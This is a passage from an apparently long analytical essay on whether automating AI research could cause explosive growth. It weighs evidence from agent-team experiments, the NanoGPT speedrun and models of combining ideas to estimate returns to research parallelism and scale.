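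Part of the reason is that a vote between two answers can't improve on the first, because ties go to the earlier answer. If a perfect checker had chosen between them, and if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed on every problem, two answers from Flash would have solved about 57 problems, as many as Opus. But some problems are harder than others, and a model that fails on a problem once is likely to fail on it again, so two answers would probably have solved fewer than 57 even with a perfect checker.

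The result is also specific to mathematics. On 100 programming problems, with one answer per problem, Flash solved 99 at 1.3 cents per answer. Opus solved 93 at 2.8 cents per answer, or 99 once the testers supplied a missing software library. A larger model can't improve much on a cheap one that already solves nearly everything. On 160 tasks that involved operating apps, Opus completed 148 and Flash at most 82. Drafting several plans and choosing one didn't raise the cheap models' average score, although some of them often failed to produce plans in the required format.

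Prices are an imperfect measure of computing power because they include profits and may help pay for training. At DeepSeek's half-price rate, generating three answers with Flash and choosing one costs 8.8 cents, slightly less than a single answer from Opus, but solves five fewer problems.

### How many copies a better model is worth

Tom Davidson has tried to convert improvements in capability into numbers of researchers, so that he can apply the growth model to AI systems that keep getting smarter. As an illustration, he supposes that making every researcher one standard deviation more productive speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5, as much as tripling the number of researchers would. He assumes that each further standard deviation has the same effect.

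The illustration implies that a is about 0.37, because 3^0.37 is 1.5. By this conversion, a researcher able enough to make progress ten times as fast would be worth about 500 ordinary ones. A critic objected that a far more intelligent researcher may be able to do things that no number of ordinary people could. Davidson accepts this but points out that the model also makes the equally unrealistic assumption that adding copies keeps helping without limit. The two errors cancel out if improvements in capability keep helping as much as they do now, which nobody can yet check.

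His estimates of how much capability improves with training also disagree. The central assumptions of his model imply that 10 times as much effective training compute makes research about 4 times as fast. He later got only 2.2 times by combining a survey of researchers at AI laboratories with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute separates a weaker expert from a stronger one.

Davidson's second estimate was at first even lower, at 1.5, because he used the respondents' answer about replacing an actual laboratory's staff with top researchers, which they thought would speed up progress 2.5 times. A reader pointed out that the right comparison was with a laboratory full of median researchers, for which the figure was 6.25. The remaining gap may be partly because Greenblatt's estimate assumes that some of the extra computing power goes into more copies and faster thinking. The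 survey may also understate the advantage of going beyond the best human experts, who might find ideas that nobody else can.

If a is 0.37, a fourfold speed-up is worth about 43 times as many copies, and a 2.2-fold speed-up is worth eight or nine times as many. Davidson doubts the 2.2-fold figure because, together with his other assumptions, it implies that doubling the number of copies would help more than doubling training, which seems wrong to him. But whether more copies would help more than more training is close to the question the estimate is supposed to answer.

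### What this implies for returns to scale

Whether these differences matter depends on how laboratories divide a growing budget between better models and more copies. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* points out that laboratories train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips but need only a few dozen to run each copy. With twice the computing power, they could run twice as many copies and also train a better model, so Epoch AI concludes that output would more than double.

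But if the better model is larger, each copy also needs more computing power. By the Chinchilla rule, a budget ten times as large pays for a model 3.2 times as large, so the laboratory can run only 3.2 times as many copies. In the model of number and size, κ is then 1/2 and λ is halfway between a and γ. Greenblatt's forecast implies about the same division. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, he estimates that a million-fold increase in effective compute might bring a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. This leaves about a thousand times as much effective compute for each copy.

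Davidson's figures give a rough estimate of λ in this model. If a model 3.2 times as large makes research 4 times as fast, γ is about 1.2. If it makes research only 2.2 times as fast, γ is about 0.7. The table uses a = 0.37 and also covers the case where better models need no more compute to run, as might happen if laboratories trained a model of the same size on more text.

| Speed-up from ten times as much training | λ if larger models cost more to run | λ if better models cost no more to run |
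|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 2.2 times | 0.53 | 0.71 |

If λ is also 0.37 for people, the threshold for explosive growth is about 1.1 when the human λ/β is 1/3, and 0.62 when it is 3/5. None of the four values reaches the higher threshold, but three exceed the lower one. When larger models take more compute to run, whether growth explodes at a human ratio of 3/5 depends on which of Davidson's two estimates is used. The values are only illustrative, because the calculation treats any increase in effective compute as coming entirely from more chips and assumes that each tenfold increase in training helps as much as the last.

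The experiments can't settle whether a larger model or more copies would be better for research, because they measure success on problems that people have already chosen and, in most cases, solved. A research laboratory also has to find its own problems, divide them up and decide which results to trust. When ten copies all attempt the same problem, their combined success is weak evidence of what they could achieve on ten different ones, so the tests may underestimate the value of many copies for research. They may overestimate it when they assume a perfect checker.

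These experiments also don't test γ for the kind of system Trammell and Korinek have in mind. A model with more parameters can still attend to only a limited amount of material in one run, and a laboratory may need thousands of runs to complete a project. An integrated system would have to connect the work of all those runs. The parallel runs don't communicate while they work, so the results also leave out anything copies could gain by working as a team.

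## What teams of AI agents gain from added members

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly runs a program or a web search, reads the result and decides what to do next. Agents can divide up a job and tell each other what they find, unlike the parallel runs in the previous section. If communication makes each added agent more useful, it raises a, the returns to number, and a laboratory has less reason to build one large system. If the agents spend most of their effort on messages, a stays low and the laboratory has more to gain from integration.

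### What coordination costs

Developers usually arrange agents in one of three ways. The agents can work independently while a program collects their answers. A lead agent can plan the job, assign parts of it to helpers and combine their results. Or the agents can message each other without a leader. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent teams in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, have a fixed leader that creates the other agents and manages the shared tasks.

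*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with these arrangements. It also included a hybrid, in which helpers have a leader but can message each other. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations, with the same prompts and tools throughout. A team had about the same total budget as a single agent, so each member got fewer steps.

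| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Tokens per success (one agent = 1) | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 1.6 | 17.2 |
| Agents that message each other | 47.7% | 26.1 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| Leader with helpers | 46.3% | 27.7 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

Success rates in the table are similar, but the cost per success differs fivefold, so the budgets can't have been equal once messages are counted. Kim and colleagues also cite a report by Anthropic that agents use 15 times more tokens, but we can't infer returns from that ratio without knowing how much more the agents achieved.

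Error amplification is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures caused. Independent agents scored 17.2, but they failed only 18% more tasks than a single agent did. They were also at a disadvantage because the program that collected their answers joined them without comparing them or taking a vote.

The averages cover tasks with very different results. On financial analysis, a leader with helpers completed 63% of tasks and a single agent completed 35%. One helper could read the news about a merger while another read the company's filings and a third looked at its operations. In a planning game based on Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three turns. A team divided the job among three agents, but only the third agent's work was necessary. The first researched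 the recipe, and the second checked the inventory, which every agent could already see.

Other results fell in between. The best team was 9% better than a single agent at finding information on the web and 6% better at office tasks, but 2% worse at fixing software faults. Across all tasks and arrangements, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average. Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to reduce performance where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This was their most robust result, although the office tasks are an exception.

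Larger teams also spend more of their effort on coordination. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7, so twice as many agents need about three times as many turns. They think that on a fixed budget, members of a team larger than three or four have too little left for their own reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that a somewhat larger team was most efficient. In its web development experiments, tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents and rose after that.

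### Larger teams with a budget for every member

Kim and colleagues mainly compare ways to divide a budget, whereas λ describes how much a larger budget adds. Measuring that requires giving each new agent its own computing power.

Zhan and colleagues at Microsoft Research gave teams of up to 1,024 agents six hours to rebuild a large program from scratch by studying how it behaved, without internet access. The teams had no leader. Each agent read what the others had done, claimed a piece of work, tested its result and merged it into the shared code. On the five hardest programs in a set of 200, the rebuilt programs passed 19.3% of tests with one agent, 20.7% with 8, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. On one of the five, the document converter pandoc, the share was 33.9% with one agent, 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

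If the score grows as n^a, where n is the number of agents, these results imply that a is only about 0.08 for all five programs and 0.07 for pandoc. But the share of tests passed is a poor measure of progress, since the remaining tests are probably harder than the first ones.

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each agent 12 hours on one of 12 tasks. The tasks included speeding up programs for graphics chips (GPUs), formalising a mathematical proof and locating the source of groundwater pollution. The agents all used the same fairly small model, shared a forum and had no leader. A scoring program rated every attempt, and a team's score was the best score any of its members achieved.

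On a machine-learning task, a single agent scored 52 out of 100 on average, the best of ten agents working separately scored 69, and a team of ten scored 79. The ten separate agents had the same computing power and number of tries as the team, so the team's extra ten points must have come from communication. Teams of ten beat ten separate agents on eight of the 12 tasks.

But adding agents didn't keep raising scores. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried teams of more than ten, scores were lower with 100 agents than with 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 on each task, by 8% to 30%, and on two of them the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated. The agents' tendency to follow each other may explain the decline. In their forum posts, they agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed, and in one run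 six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. This helps a small team build on good work, but it can leave a hundred agents improving the same solution. The forum's design may also have contributed, because in the two largest team sizes its index listed only new and unread posts. Wang and colleagues ran each large team size only one to five times per task.

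*Athanor* (2026) also reports that its team of agents settled on a single recipe early, although the team turned a raw language model into a general assistant about as good as the one the model's developer had released. Making agents commit to different approaches might help. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), each agent must claim a numbered slot, look at the slots already taken, and then declare an approach of its own. This is a version of the shared list that lets researchers avoid unknowingly duplicating each other's work.

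Wang and colleagues found that leaders didn't help in their experiments. They tested teams whose members reported to a leader and didn't communicate with each other. On the pollution task, the best of ten such teams scored 68, while teams without a leader averaged 77. Members had to wait for the leader, and findings could spread only through it. A leader was better suited to Kim and colleagues' financial tasks because someone had to combine several pieces of research into one answer.

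The same difference may explain why Zhan and colleagues' scores were still rising at 1,024 agents, while Wang and colleagues' fell before 100. A large program has thousands of parts, and each part that works adds to the score, so an agent can be useful without having a better idea than the others. In Wang and colleagues' tasks only the best solution counts, so the hundredth agent is useful only if it improves on what the other 99 have found or helps them to do so. Research involves both kinds of work, and a is probably higher for carrying out a research programme than for finding the idea behind it.

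The proportional gain from adding agents may also fall as teams grow. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula to the performance of a system of AI research agents, measured as a percentage. In the formula, the ratio of performance to its shortfall from 100% grows with the product of the logarithms of the number of agents and the time they have. Once there are many agents, each doubling therefore adds about the same amount to this ratio, which is a shrinking proportion of the total. Going from 500 to 1,000 agents, for example, adds about as much as going from 50 to 100. The formula fits closely, but its designers chose one in which performance levels off, so it is weak evidence about teams much larger than those they tested.

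### The NanoGPT speedrun

Unlike these tasks, the NanoGPT speedrun has a long record of what people achieved on the same problem. It is a public contest in which anyone can submit a faster program for training a small language model to a set loss on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half, a 31-fold speedup.

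In April 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, classified the records by originality. Shallow and moderate improvements, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a setting, together made training 21 times as fast. Deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5, though one of them, an optimiser called Muon, has since been used to train much larger models. Four records were credited to an AI agent along with a person, and METR rated all four as shallow or moderate. One would expect about the same from four recent human records picked at random, so this is weak evidence of how agents compare with people.

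In July 2026 METR estimated how much work progress on the speedrun takes. Two leading contributors said that six of their improvements, which together saved 9.8%, took about 24 hours each. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, and scaled its estimates up because they were lower than the contributors' own. The two methods suggest about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The true figure could be much higher, because this estimate leaves out most of the background research and discussion that the contributors drew on.

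METR then used this figure to define an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people only below this horizon. METR started six models from a record set in March 2026, each with 32 GPUs and a budget of up to $10,000 over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, which gave it a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300. Two older models appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of how much people would need to spend. Opus's would be $120 if people needed $1,000 for each 1% improvement, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000.

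An expenditure horizon exists only if an agent's returns diminish faster than people's. METR explains why this might happen by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches will pick those quickly and cheaply, but will find few apples left on a second run. If copies of an agent all reach the same branches, adding copies brings diminishing returns just as adding time does. The speedrun's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", although he liked some of them and would have accepted about 70% of their ideas.

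The AI company Prime Intellect had already tried agents on a different track of the contest, where contestants aim to reach the target in the fewest training steps and can change little except the optimiser and its settings. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using 14,000 GPU-hours. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% better than the human record of 2,990. The agents combined and tuned known methods well, but neither improved on the baseline when the company required every idea to be new.

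This is a company's account of its own project, and the agents weren't fully autonomous. People intervened about 100 times, and both agents drew on methods that human contestants were publishing during the run. Communication between agents also went wrong when a monitoring agent reported that Codex had reached 3,027 steps instead of about 2,950, because it had looked only at results that Codex had formally saved. An integrated system with shared memory might avoid such mistakes, but so might better record-keeping.

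### Why a slowing run doesn't reveal λ

These runs slow down as they go on, and one might try to estimate λ from the slowdown. In another company account, SkyPilot, whose software runs jobs on cloud computers, gave Claude Code 16 GPUs for eight hours. The agent had to improve a small language model that it could train for only five minutes at a time. It cut the loss by 0.022 in its first 200 or so experiments, by 0.004 in the next 220, by 0.003 in the next 280 and by almost nothing in the last 210.

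The same agent had the same 16 GPUs throughout, so the slowdown doesn't show what adding more would do. Two possible causes would produce the same curve. The agent may have tried the best ideas first, leaving only harder ones, which would count toward β. Or the 10 to 13 experiments it ran at once may have overlapped more as it ran out of different things to try, which would count toward λ.

SkyPilot also says that 16 GPUs reached the best result nine times as fast as one would have, in 8 hours instead of 72. Taken at face value, this gives a λ of 0.79. But SkyPilot only simulated the run with one GPU, and 72 hours is the time about 700 experiments would take at ten an hour. An agent that saw each result before choosing the next experiment might have needed fewer experiments, though only a real run with one GPU could settle this. SkyPilot thinks such an agent would have done worse, because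 it could have tried one unhelpful change to the model's width and given up on the idea, whereas the agent with 16 GPUs tried six widths at once and saw the trend.

A steady rate of progress is just as hard to interpret. METR found that each 1% improvement in the speedrun took people about the same number of hours even as training became twice as fast, and concluded that β was close to zero over that range. This treats progress as proportional to effort, which amounts to assuming that λ is 1. In the growth model, with n people working at once, the hours needed for each 1% are proportional to

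A^β · n^(1−λ)

If λ and β were both 0.5, halving the number of people working at once while doubling training speed would also have left the cost unchanged. METR itself doubts that β would stay near zero over a wider range.

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) counted experiments instead of hours when it compared a team of agents with a single agent on a similar model-training task. The team needed 34 experiments to reach a loss that the single agent reached after 65. Members criticised each other's proposals before running them and kept a list of dead ends, so they wasted fewer experiments. But the count leaves out the computing power that the extra agents used to think, and λ has to include it.

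### A test that separates λ from β

Trammell's proposal to compare larger and larger groups of agents over a fixed period, on a task such as NanoGPT training, avoids most of these problems. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and how far better coordination tools raise that size.

A fixed period doesn't remove β completely, however, because a larger group gets further and so reaches harder problems. If A starts at 1 and n agents work for a fixed time, the growth model gives

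(A^β − 1)/β ∝ n^λ

The estimate of λ from one of Wang and colleagues' tasks depends heavily on β. In 12 hours, one agent made a GPU program 3.6 times as fast on average, and a team of ten made it 6.7 times as fast. These results give a λ of about 0.18 if β is close to zero, 0.35 if β = 1, and 0.83 if β = 3, so they are consistent with either steeply diminishing or nearly proportional returns.

Measuring how long each group takes to reach the same level solves this problem. At any given level of technology, n agents make progress n^λ times as fast as one agent, so

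time for n agents / time for one agent = n^(−λ)

This doesn't depend on β, because all groups must overcome the same difficulties. It also doesn't depend on whether twice the score represents twice the progress, because the comparison uses only the time at which each group reaches a given score.

In Zhan and colleagues' results for pandoc, eight agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 90-minute check, 32 agents by the 60-minute check and 128 agents by the 30-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, which gives a λ of roughly 0.4. Because the checks were half an hour apart, we can only be sure that λ was at least 0.25. Even that is several times the 0.07 that the final scores suggest, and the estimate of 0.4 is close to the 0.37 implied by Davidson's illustration of how copies speed up research. *ENPIRE* (2026) measured time in a similar way for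 agents that each had a robot to experiment with, and larger teams found a reliable way to control the robot much sooner.

This method can also give a λ above 1 for a reason that has little to do with teamwork. On the machine-learning task, Wang and colleagues' single agents scored 52.0 after six hours and only 52.7 after twelve, while two agents who shared a forum scored about 57 after six hours. Doubling the number of agents cut the time needed to reach 52.7 by more than half, which looks like increasing returns. But two separate agents also did better in six hours than one did in twelve, so the single agent had most likely got stuck. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that teams of agents also stop improving, and that they start improving again when made to forget their earlier work. A fair test would let a single agent start afresh when it gets stuck, so that the measured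 benefit of a larger group doesn't include gains one agent could make alone.

Nobody seems to have published results from Trammell's test on the NanoGPT speedrun itself. The closest may be a comparison in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, where four agents working in parallel did no better than one on a similar model-training task. On a programming contest problem, four agents scored 21% higher than one. Four agents are too few to show how returns change with scale, and a higher final score doesn't measure how much time the extra agents saved.

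METR's experience suggests other conditions for a good test. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent can mistake luck for progress, and a larger group has more chances to get lucky. To guard against this, METR reran every apparent improvement more than 40 times. Agents should start from a recent record, because models may have learned about older ones in training. The number of GPUs should grow with the number of agents, because λ describes the effect of increasing all research inputs together. A separate test with a fixed number of GPUs would show how much the extra agents add without more experiments.

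All this would be expensive. At METR's budget of $10,000 for one agent, a single run with a hundred agents would cost about $1 million, and researchers would need several runs at each team size.

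## Whether larger systems find combinations of ideas that smaller ones miss

Tests of AI models and agent teams mostly concern λ. Trammell and Korinek also suggest that larger systems could face a lower β, meaning that ideas would get harder to find more slowly. If new ideas are combinations of old ones, people may miss some because a human brain can't consider many ideas at once. If λ/β is 1/3 for human researchers and λ doesn't change, β would have to fall by two thirds for automated research to sustain itself. If the human ratio is 3/5, β would have to fall by two fifths. If the ratio starts at 1/3 and β only halves, λ would have to rise by half instead of tripling.

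### How fast combinations multiply

Gutenberg's printing press, an example in Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth*, combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and a wine press. Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) builds a growth model in which new ideas come from combining existing ones. It compares research to the work of an agricultural station that crosses plant varieties to produce better ones.

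Ten ideas can form 45 pairs and 120 triples, while a hundred can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. If we count combinations of every size, each new idea doubles the total, because each existing combination can be used with or without it. Ten ideas therefore have 2^10, or about a thousand, combinations, and a hundred have about 10^30.

With so many possible combinations, researchers are unlikely to run out of new ones to try. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is how many potential ideas people can turn into usable ones. A larger AI system could lower β only if it kept easing that limit as knowledge grew.

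### A model of reach and search

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, worked combinations into the idea production function. A is now the number of ideas in the world, which they also treat as the level of technology. A single researcher can reach A^φ of these ideas, from memory or by looking them up, with φ between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, a researcher reaches 100 ideas out of 10,000, which is 1%, but only 1,000 out of a million, which is 0.1%. This shrinking share is the burden of knowledge. The ideas within reach can form

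Z = 2^(A^φ)

combinations. Most are useless, and researchers already know many of the useful ones, so the number of discoveries each researcher makes in a given period is

μ · (Z^σ − 1)/σ

Here μ is a constant that scales the number of discoveries, and σ, between 0 and 1, measures how well researchers can search the combinations. As σ approaches 0, the expression approaches μ · ln 2 · A^φ. Discoveries then grow only in proportion to the number of ideas within reach, although the number of combinations grows exponentially. Agrawal and colleagues compare this case to a purely local search, in which an inventor starts from something that works and changes one component at a time.

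Multiplying by L^λ gives the discoveries of all researchers together, and dividing by A gives the growth rate. With σ at 0,

g_A ∝ L^λ · A^(φ−1)

This is the idea production function with β = 1 − φ. Here, ideas get harder to find only because each researcher reaches a shrinking share of them.

AI could change any of the three parameters. Raising μ is a one-time gain and leaves β as it was.

Raising φ lowers β permanently. Agrawal and colleagues expect search tools to do this, citing BenchSci, which helps drug researchers find suitable compounds among those described in millions of papers. Suppose human λ is 0.3 and λ/β is 1/3, so β is 0.9 and φ is 0.1. A researcher's reach then grows by 7% each time the world's knowledge doubles. For automated research to sustain itself at the same λ, reach would have to grow by 62% per doubling. If λ/β is instead 3/5, human reach grows by 41%, which is much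 closer to the 62% needed. A system that could reach every idea would have a φ of 1 and a β of 0, and any λ above zero would then make growth explosive.

In this version of the model, φ is above 0, so β is below 1. This version can therefore match the American record only if human λ is also low, or if 1% more ideas raises productivity by much less than 1%.

Raising σ has the largest effect. The table assumes that the world has 10,000 ideas, each researcher can reach 100 of them, and μ is 1.

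| σ | Discoveries per researcher | β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.31 |
| 0.02 | 150 | 0.08 |
| 0.03 | 233 | −0.19 |

If β is negative, each advance makes the next one easier, so growth accelerates even with a fixed number of researchers. β falls as knowledge grows, from 0.31 to 0.08 if the world's knowledge quadruples while σ stays at 0.01. Agrawal and colleagues show that growth eventually rises without bound for any fixed σ above zero.

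They avoid this outcome by assuming that σ shrinks towards zero as knowledge accumulates, because complexity eventually overwhelms any search method. Under this assumption, a new AI technology that raises σ speeds up growth temporarily but doesn't change the long-run rate. They say the assumption is appealing partly because it rules out unbounded growth, so the model isn't evidence that growth couldn't explode.

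AI's lasting effect on β depends on how fast σ shrinks. If σ halves whenever the number of ideas within reach doubles, discoveries are again proportional to reach, and β returns to 0.5. AI would lower β permanently only if σ fell more slowly than that. Nobody seems to have measured σ for people or machines.

### Holding ideas together or exchanging summaries

Agrawal and colleagues extend the model to teams. If m researchers all know different things, their team can reach m · A^φ ideas. When σ is 0, merging two equal teams doesn't change their total number of discoveries, so it makes no difference how researchers are grouped. When σ is 0.01, two teams that each reach 100 ideas make 200 discoveries in total, while a merged team that reaches 200 ideas makes 300.

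This is a possible source of the increasing returns that the argument about λ needs when β is 1, but only if the members know different things. If their knowledge overlaps completely, the team in this model does no better than one member. Copies of an AI model start out with the same knowledge, so they must read different material before they gain anything from combining what they know.

How much a language model can attend to at once may be the tighter limit. Suppose 100 ideas are relevant to a problem and ten small systems can each attend to ten of them. If they split the ideas evenly and never swap, together they can consider only 450 of the 4,950 pairs and 1,200 of the 161,700 triples.

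Smaller systems that can each consider only ten of the 100 ideas at once could also swap ideas and try new sets of ten. They would need at least 110 sets to cover every pair and at least 1,348 to cover every triple, which is not many for a computer. Covering every combination of five would take at least about 300,000 sets, and none of these systems could ever consider eleven ideas at once. A system that could attend to all 100 could consider any of the roughly 10^30 possible combinations, although it couldn't work through them all.

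Summaries would let each small system consider more ideas at once, but which part of an idea matters may depend on what the idea is combined with. A chemist's summary of a failed coating might leave out that it conducts electricity, which is the only thing a battery designer would want to know.

Small systems can also build a large combination in stages, by joining two ideas and then adding a third, if the partial combinations look promising enough to keep. Agrawal and colleagues describe problems where this fails as rugged landscapes. In these problems, the value of each component depends on many others, so changing one at a time may never lead to the best combination. A larger system's advantage should be greatest on such problems, but they are also the hardest for it to search.

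A larger reach doesn't by itself lower β. If a system can always reach ten times as many ideas as a person, its reach grows no faster than a person's as knowledge accumulates, so with σ at 0 this is another one-time gain. Trammell and Korinek refer to models that are both large and growing. If the models grow because a laboratory buys more chips, research input has risen, so by definition the gain belongs in λ. It belongs in β if better technology lets the same chips hold more ideas at once. Growth is explosive when λ exceeds β, so the classification doesn't matter as long as the gain is counted only once.

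### Most combinations fail

A list of possible combinations of ideas has little value until someone tests which ones work. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023), by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, models this part of research as a search with costly tests. They had come to think that a model of combining ideas might suit only an AI with something like human general intelligence. The AI tools of the time searched fixed sets of designs, such as possible molecules. They wrote this before AI agents could run the kinds of research projects that METR and others have since tested them on.

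In the 2023 model, a person or an AI system estimates each design's probability of success, q, and ranks the designs from highest to lowest q. The innovator tests them in order until one succeeds. If a success is worth 1 and each test costs c, a design is worth testing only if q is at least c, so the innovator gives up at the first design with q below c.

For example, suppose a success is worth $1 million and a test costs $20,000, so the innovator tests only designs with at least a 2% chance of success. At first, 20 designs have a 5% chance each and the rest fall below 2%. If the innovator stops at the first success, they succeed 64% of the time and run 12.8 tests on average. A better predictor narrows the field to five designs with a 20% chance each. The innovator then succeeds 67% of the time with only 3.4 tests on average, so the number of tests per success falls from 20 to five.

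Better prediction can also lead to more testing. If a prediction model found 50 designs that each had a 5% chance of working, an innovator who tested them one at a time until one worked would succeed 92% of the time and run 18.5 tests on average. Agrawal and colleagues treat prediction and testing as complements because better predictions make investing in testing more worthwhile.

If every design has to be tested, even a perfect predictor can't reduce the number of tests below one per success. Going from 20 tests per success to one is a 20-fold gain, but it can happen only once. If β is 1, and ideas get harder to find only because a smaller share of tests succeed, just over four doublings of technology would cancel the gain. Lowering β permanently would require predictions to keep improving as the search got harder, and they couldn't improve further once every test succeeded.

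The innovator's profit also depends on whether it tests designs one at a time or together. Testing the five best designs one at a time uses 3.4 tests on average, because the innovator can stop after the first success. Testing them together always uses five tests but takes no longer than a single test. Agrawal and colleagues find that testing one design at a time is more profitable when tests are fast, while testing several together is better when tests are slow. Fast tests also let the predictor learn from each result before choosing the next design. An innovator may test a design that is unlikely to work because the result would improve later predictions.

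The 2023 paper also contrasts this approach with earlier work by Jones, who identified conditions under which a combinatorial explosion of possibilities produces ordinary exponential growth, even if extremely good ideas are very rare. For instance, if the values of combinations follow an exponential distribution, the best of n combinations is worth roughly ln n on average. Going from ten ideas to a hundred then multiplies the number of combinations by about 10^27 but makes the best one only about ten times as good. Agrawal and colleagues object that Jones's approach requires someone to evaluate every combination. If that is impossible, the value of a larger system depends on how well it chooses which combinations to test.

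### What AI has combined so far

Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides research into choosing a question, finding an idea, generating designs and testing them. He thinks AI has so far helped most with generating designs, especially where there is plenty of data and a clear measure of success. In drug discovery, AI can screen billions of the roughly 10^60 molecules that might work as drugs, but clinical trials still take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug. In chip design, AI lays out circuits in hours instead of months, but manufacturers still have to make the chips and test their reliability.

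Oettl's formula calculates research productivity by multiplying four numbers, one for each stage. Doubling the number for design would double productivity however slow testing was, so the formula understates how much slow testing limits research in his own examples. If testing is a real bottleneck, the extra designs just wait to be tested. In software, testing also happens on a computer, so an AI system can repeat the whole cycle thousands of times. Any fall in β is therefore likely to be greater in software than in medicine.

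The evidence on whether AI brings distant ideas together is indirect. Oettl reports a 2026 study by Hao and colleagues of 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published three times as many papers as others and received 4.8 times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics and 22% less follow-on engagement between scientists. AI may draw people towards established problems with plenty of data, where they are less likely to make unusual combinations. However, the researchers who adopted AI may have been more productive anyway, and they could still combine ideas in new ways within a narrower range of topics. The study also looked at people using AI tools, not large systems doing research themselves.

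Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more direct test, which Oettl calls the "Einstein Test". Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity. Oettl wrote in April 2026 that current AI could not do this.

An experiment could train systems of several sizes on everything published before a certain date, then count how many later discoveries that combined different fields each could find. It would count many discoveries because a single famous one would reveal little about the effect of size. Groups of smaller copies would get the same total computing power and number of tests as one large system. Repeating the experiment with later cut-off dates would show whether the large system's lead grows as knowledge accumulates, as it should if larger systems face a lower β.

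## Limits on how much research can be done at once

So far λ has mostly been a constant, so doubling research input speeds up progress by the same percentage whether a laboratory has a thousand researchers or a billion. This can't hold at every scale. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million expert AI researchers, while leading companies employ thousands of people. They also average three estimates for AI software from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If a company went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million and λ stayed at 1.40, progress would be about 400,000 times as fast, and a year's progress would take about 80 seconds.

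Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Korinek, don't make this prediction and warn that the growth model may not apply to extremely large amounts of research labour, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Ho and Whitfill are similarly concerned about using the model far outside the range of past data. λ must fall at some scale, and the case for larger systems depends on how soon it does.

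### What holds back one large machine

Under Amdahl's law, the sequential part of a task limits the speedup from extra processors. At the scale of a data centre, even a tiny sequential part greatly reduces the speedup. If one hundred-thousandth of a task is sequential, the speedup from 100,000 chips is halved from 100,000 to 50,000, and adding 1% more chips increases the speed by only about 0.5%. If a thousandth of the task is sequential, 100,000 chips are only about 990 times as fast as one.

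Time that chips spend waiting for data has the same effect as sequential work. Nvidia's H100, the chip used in the NanoGPT speedrun, can read its own memory at more than three terabytes a second. It can send about 450 gigabytes a second to other chips in the same server, but a typical network link to other servers carries only about 50.

Dividing a task among more chips also increases the amount of data they exchange. Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. We can picture each multiplication as a cube whose volume represents the calculations and whose surface represents the numbers going in and out. If engineers cut the cube into eight smaller cubes, each chip gets an eighth of the calculations but needs a quarter of the data. Using eight times as many chips therefore doubles the communication per calculation. Engineers can avoid this by enlarging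 the whole cube as they add chips, which means training a wider model or processing more text at once.

But processing more text at once has diminishing returns. A model learns in steps. In each step it processes a batch of text and adjusts its weights, and the next step can't begin until the new weights are ready. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described how the number of steps needed to reach a given level of performance depends on the batch size B:

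steps = S_min · (1 + B_c/B)

S_min is the number of training steps needed with unlimited batch size, and B_c is a critical batch size that depends on the task. At the critical size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps. Batches ten times that size would cut the number of steps by 45% but use 5.5 times as much computing power.

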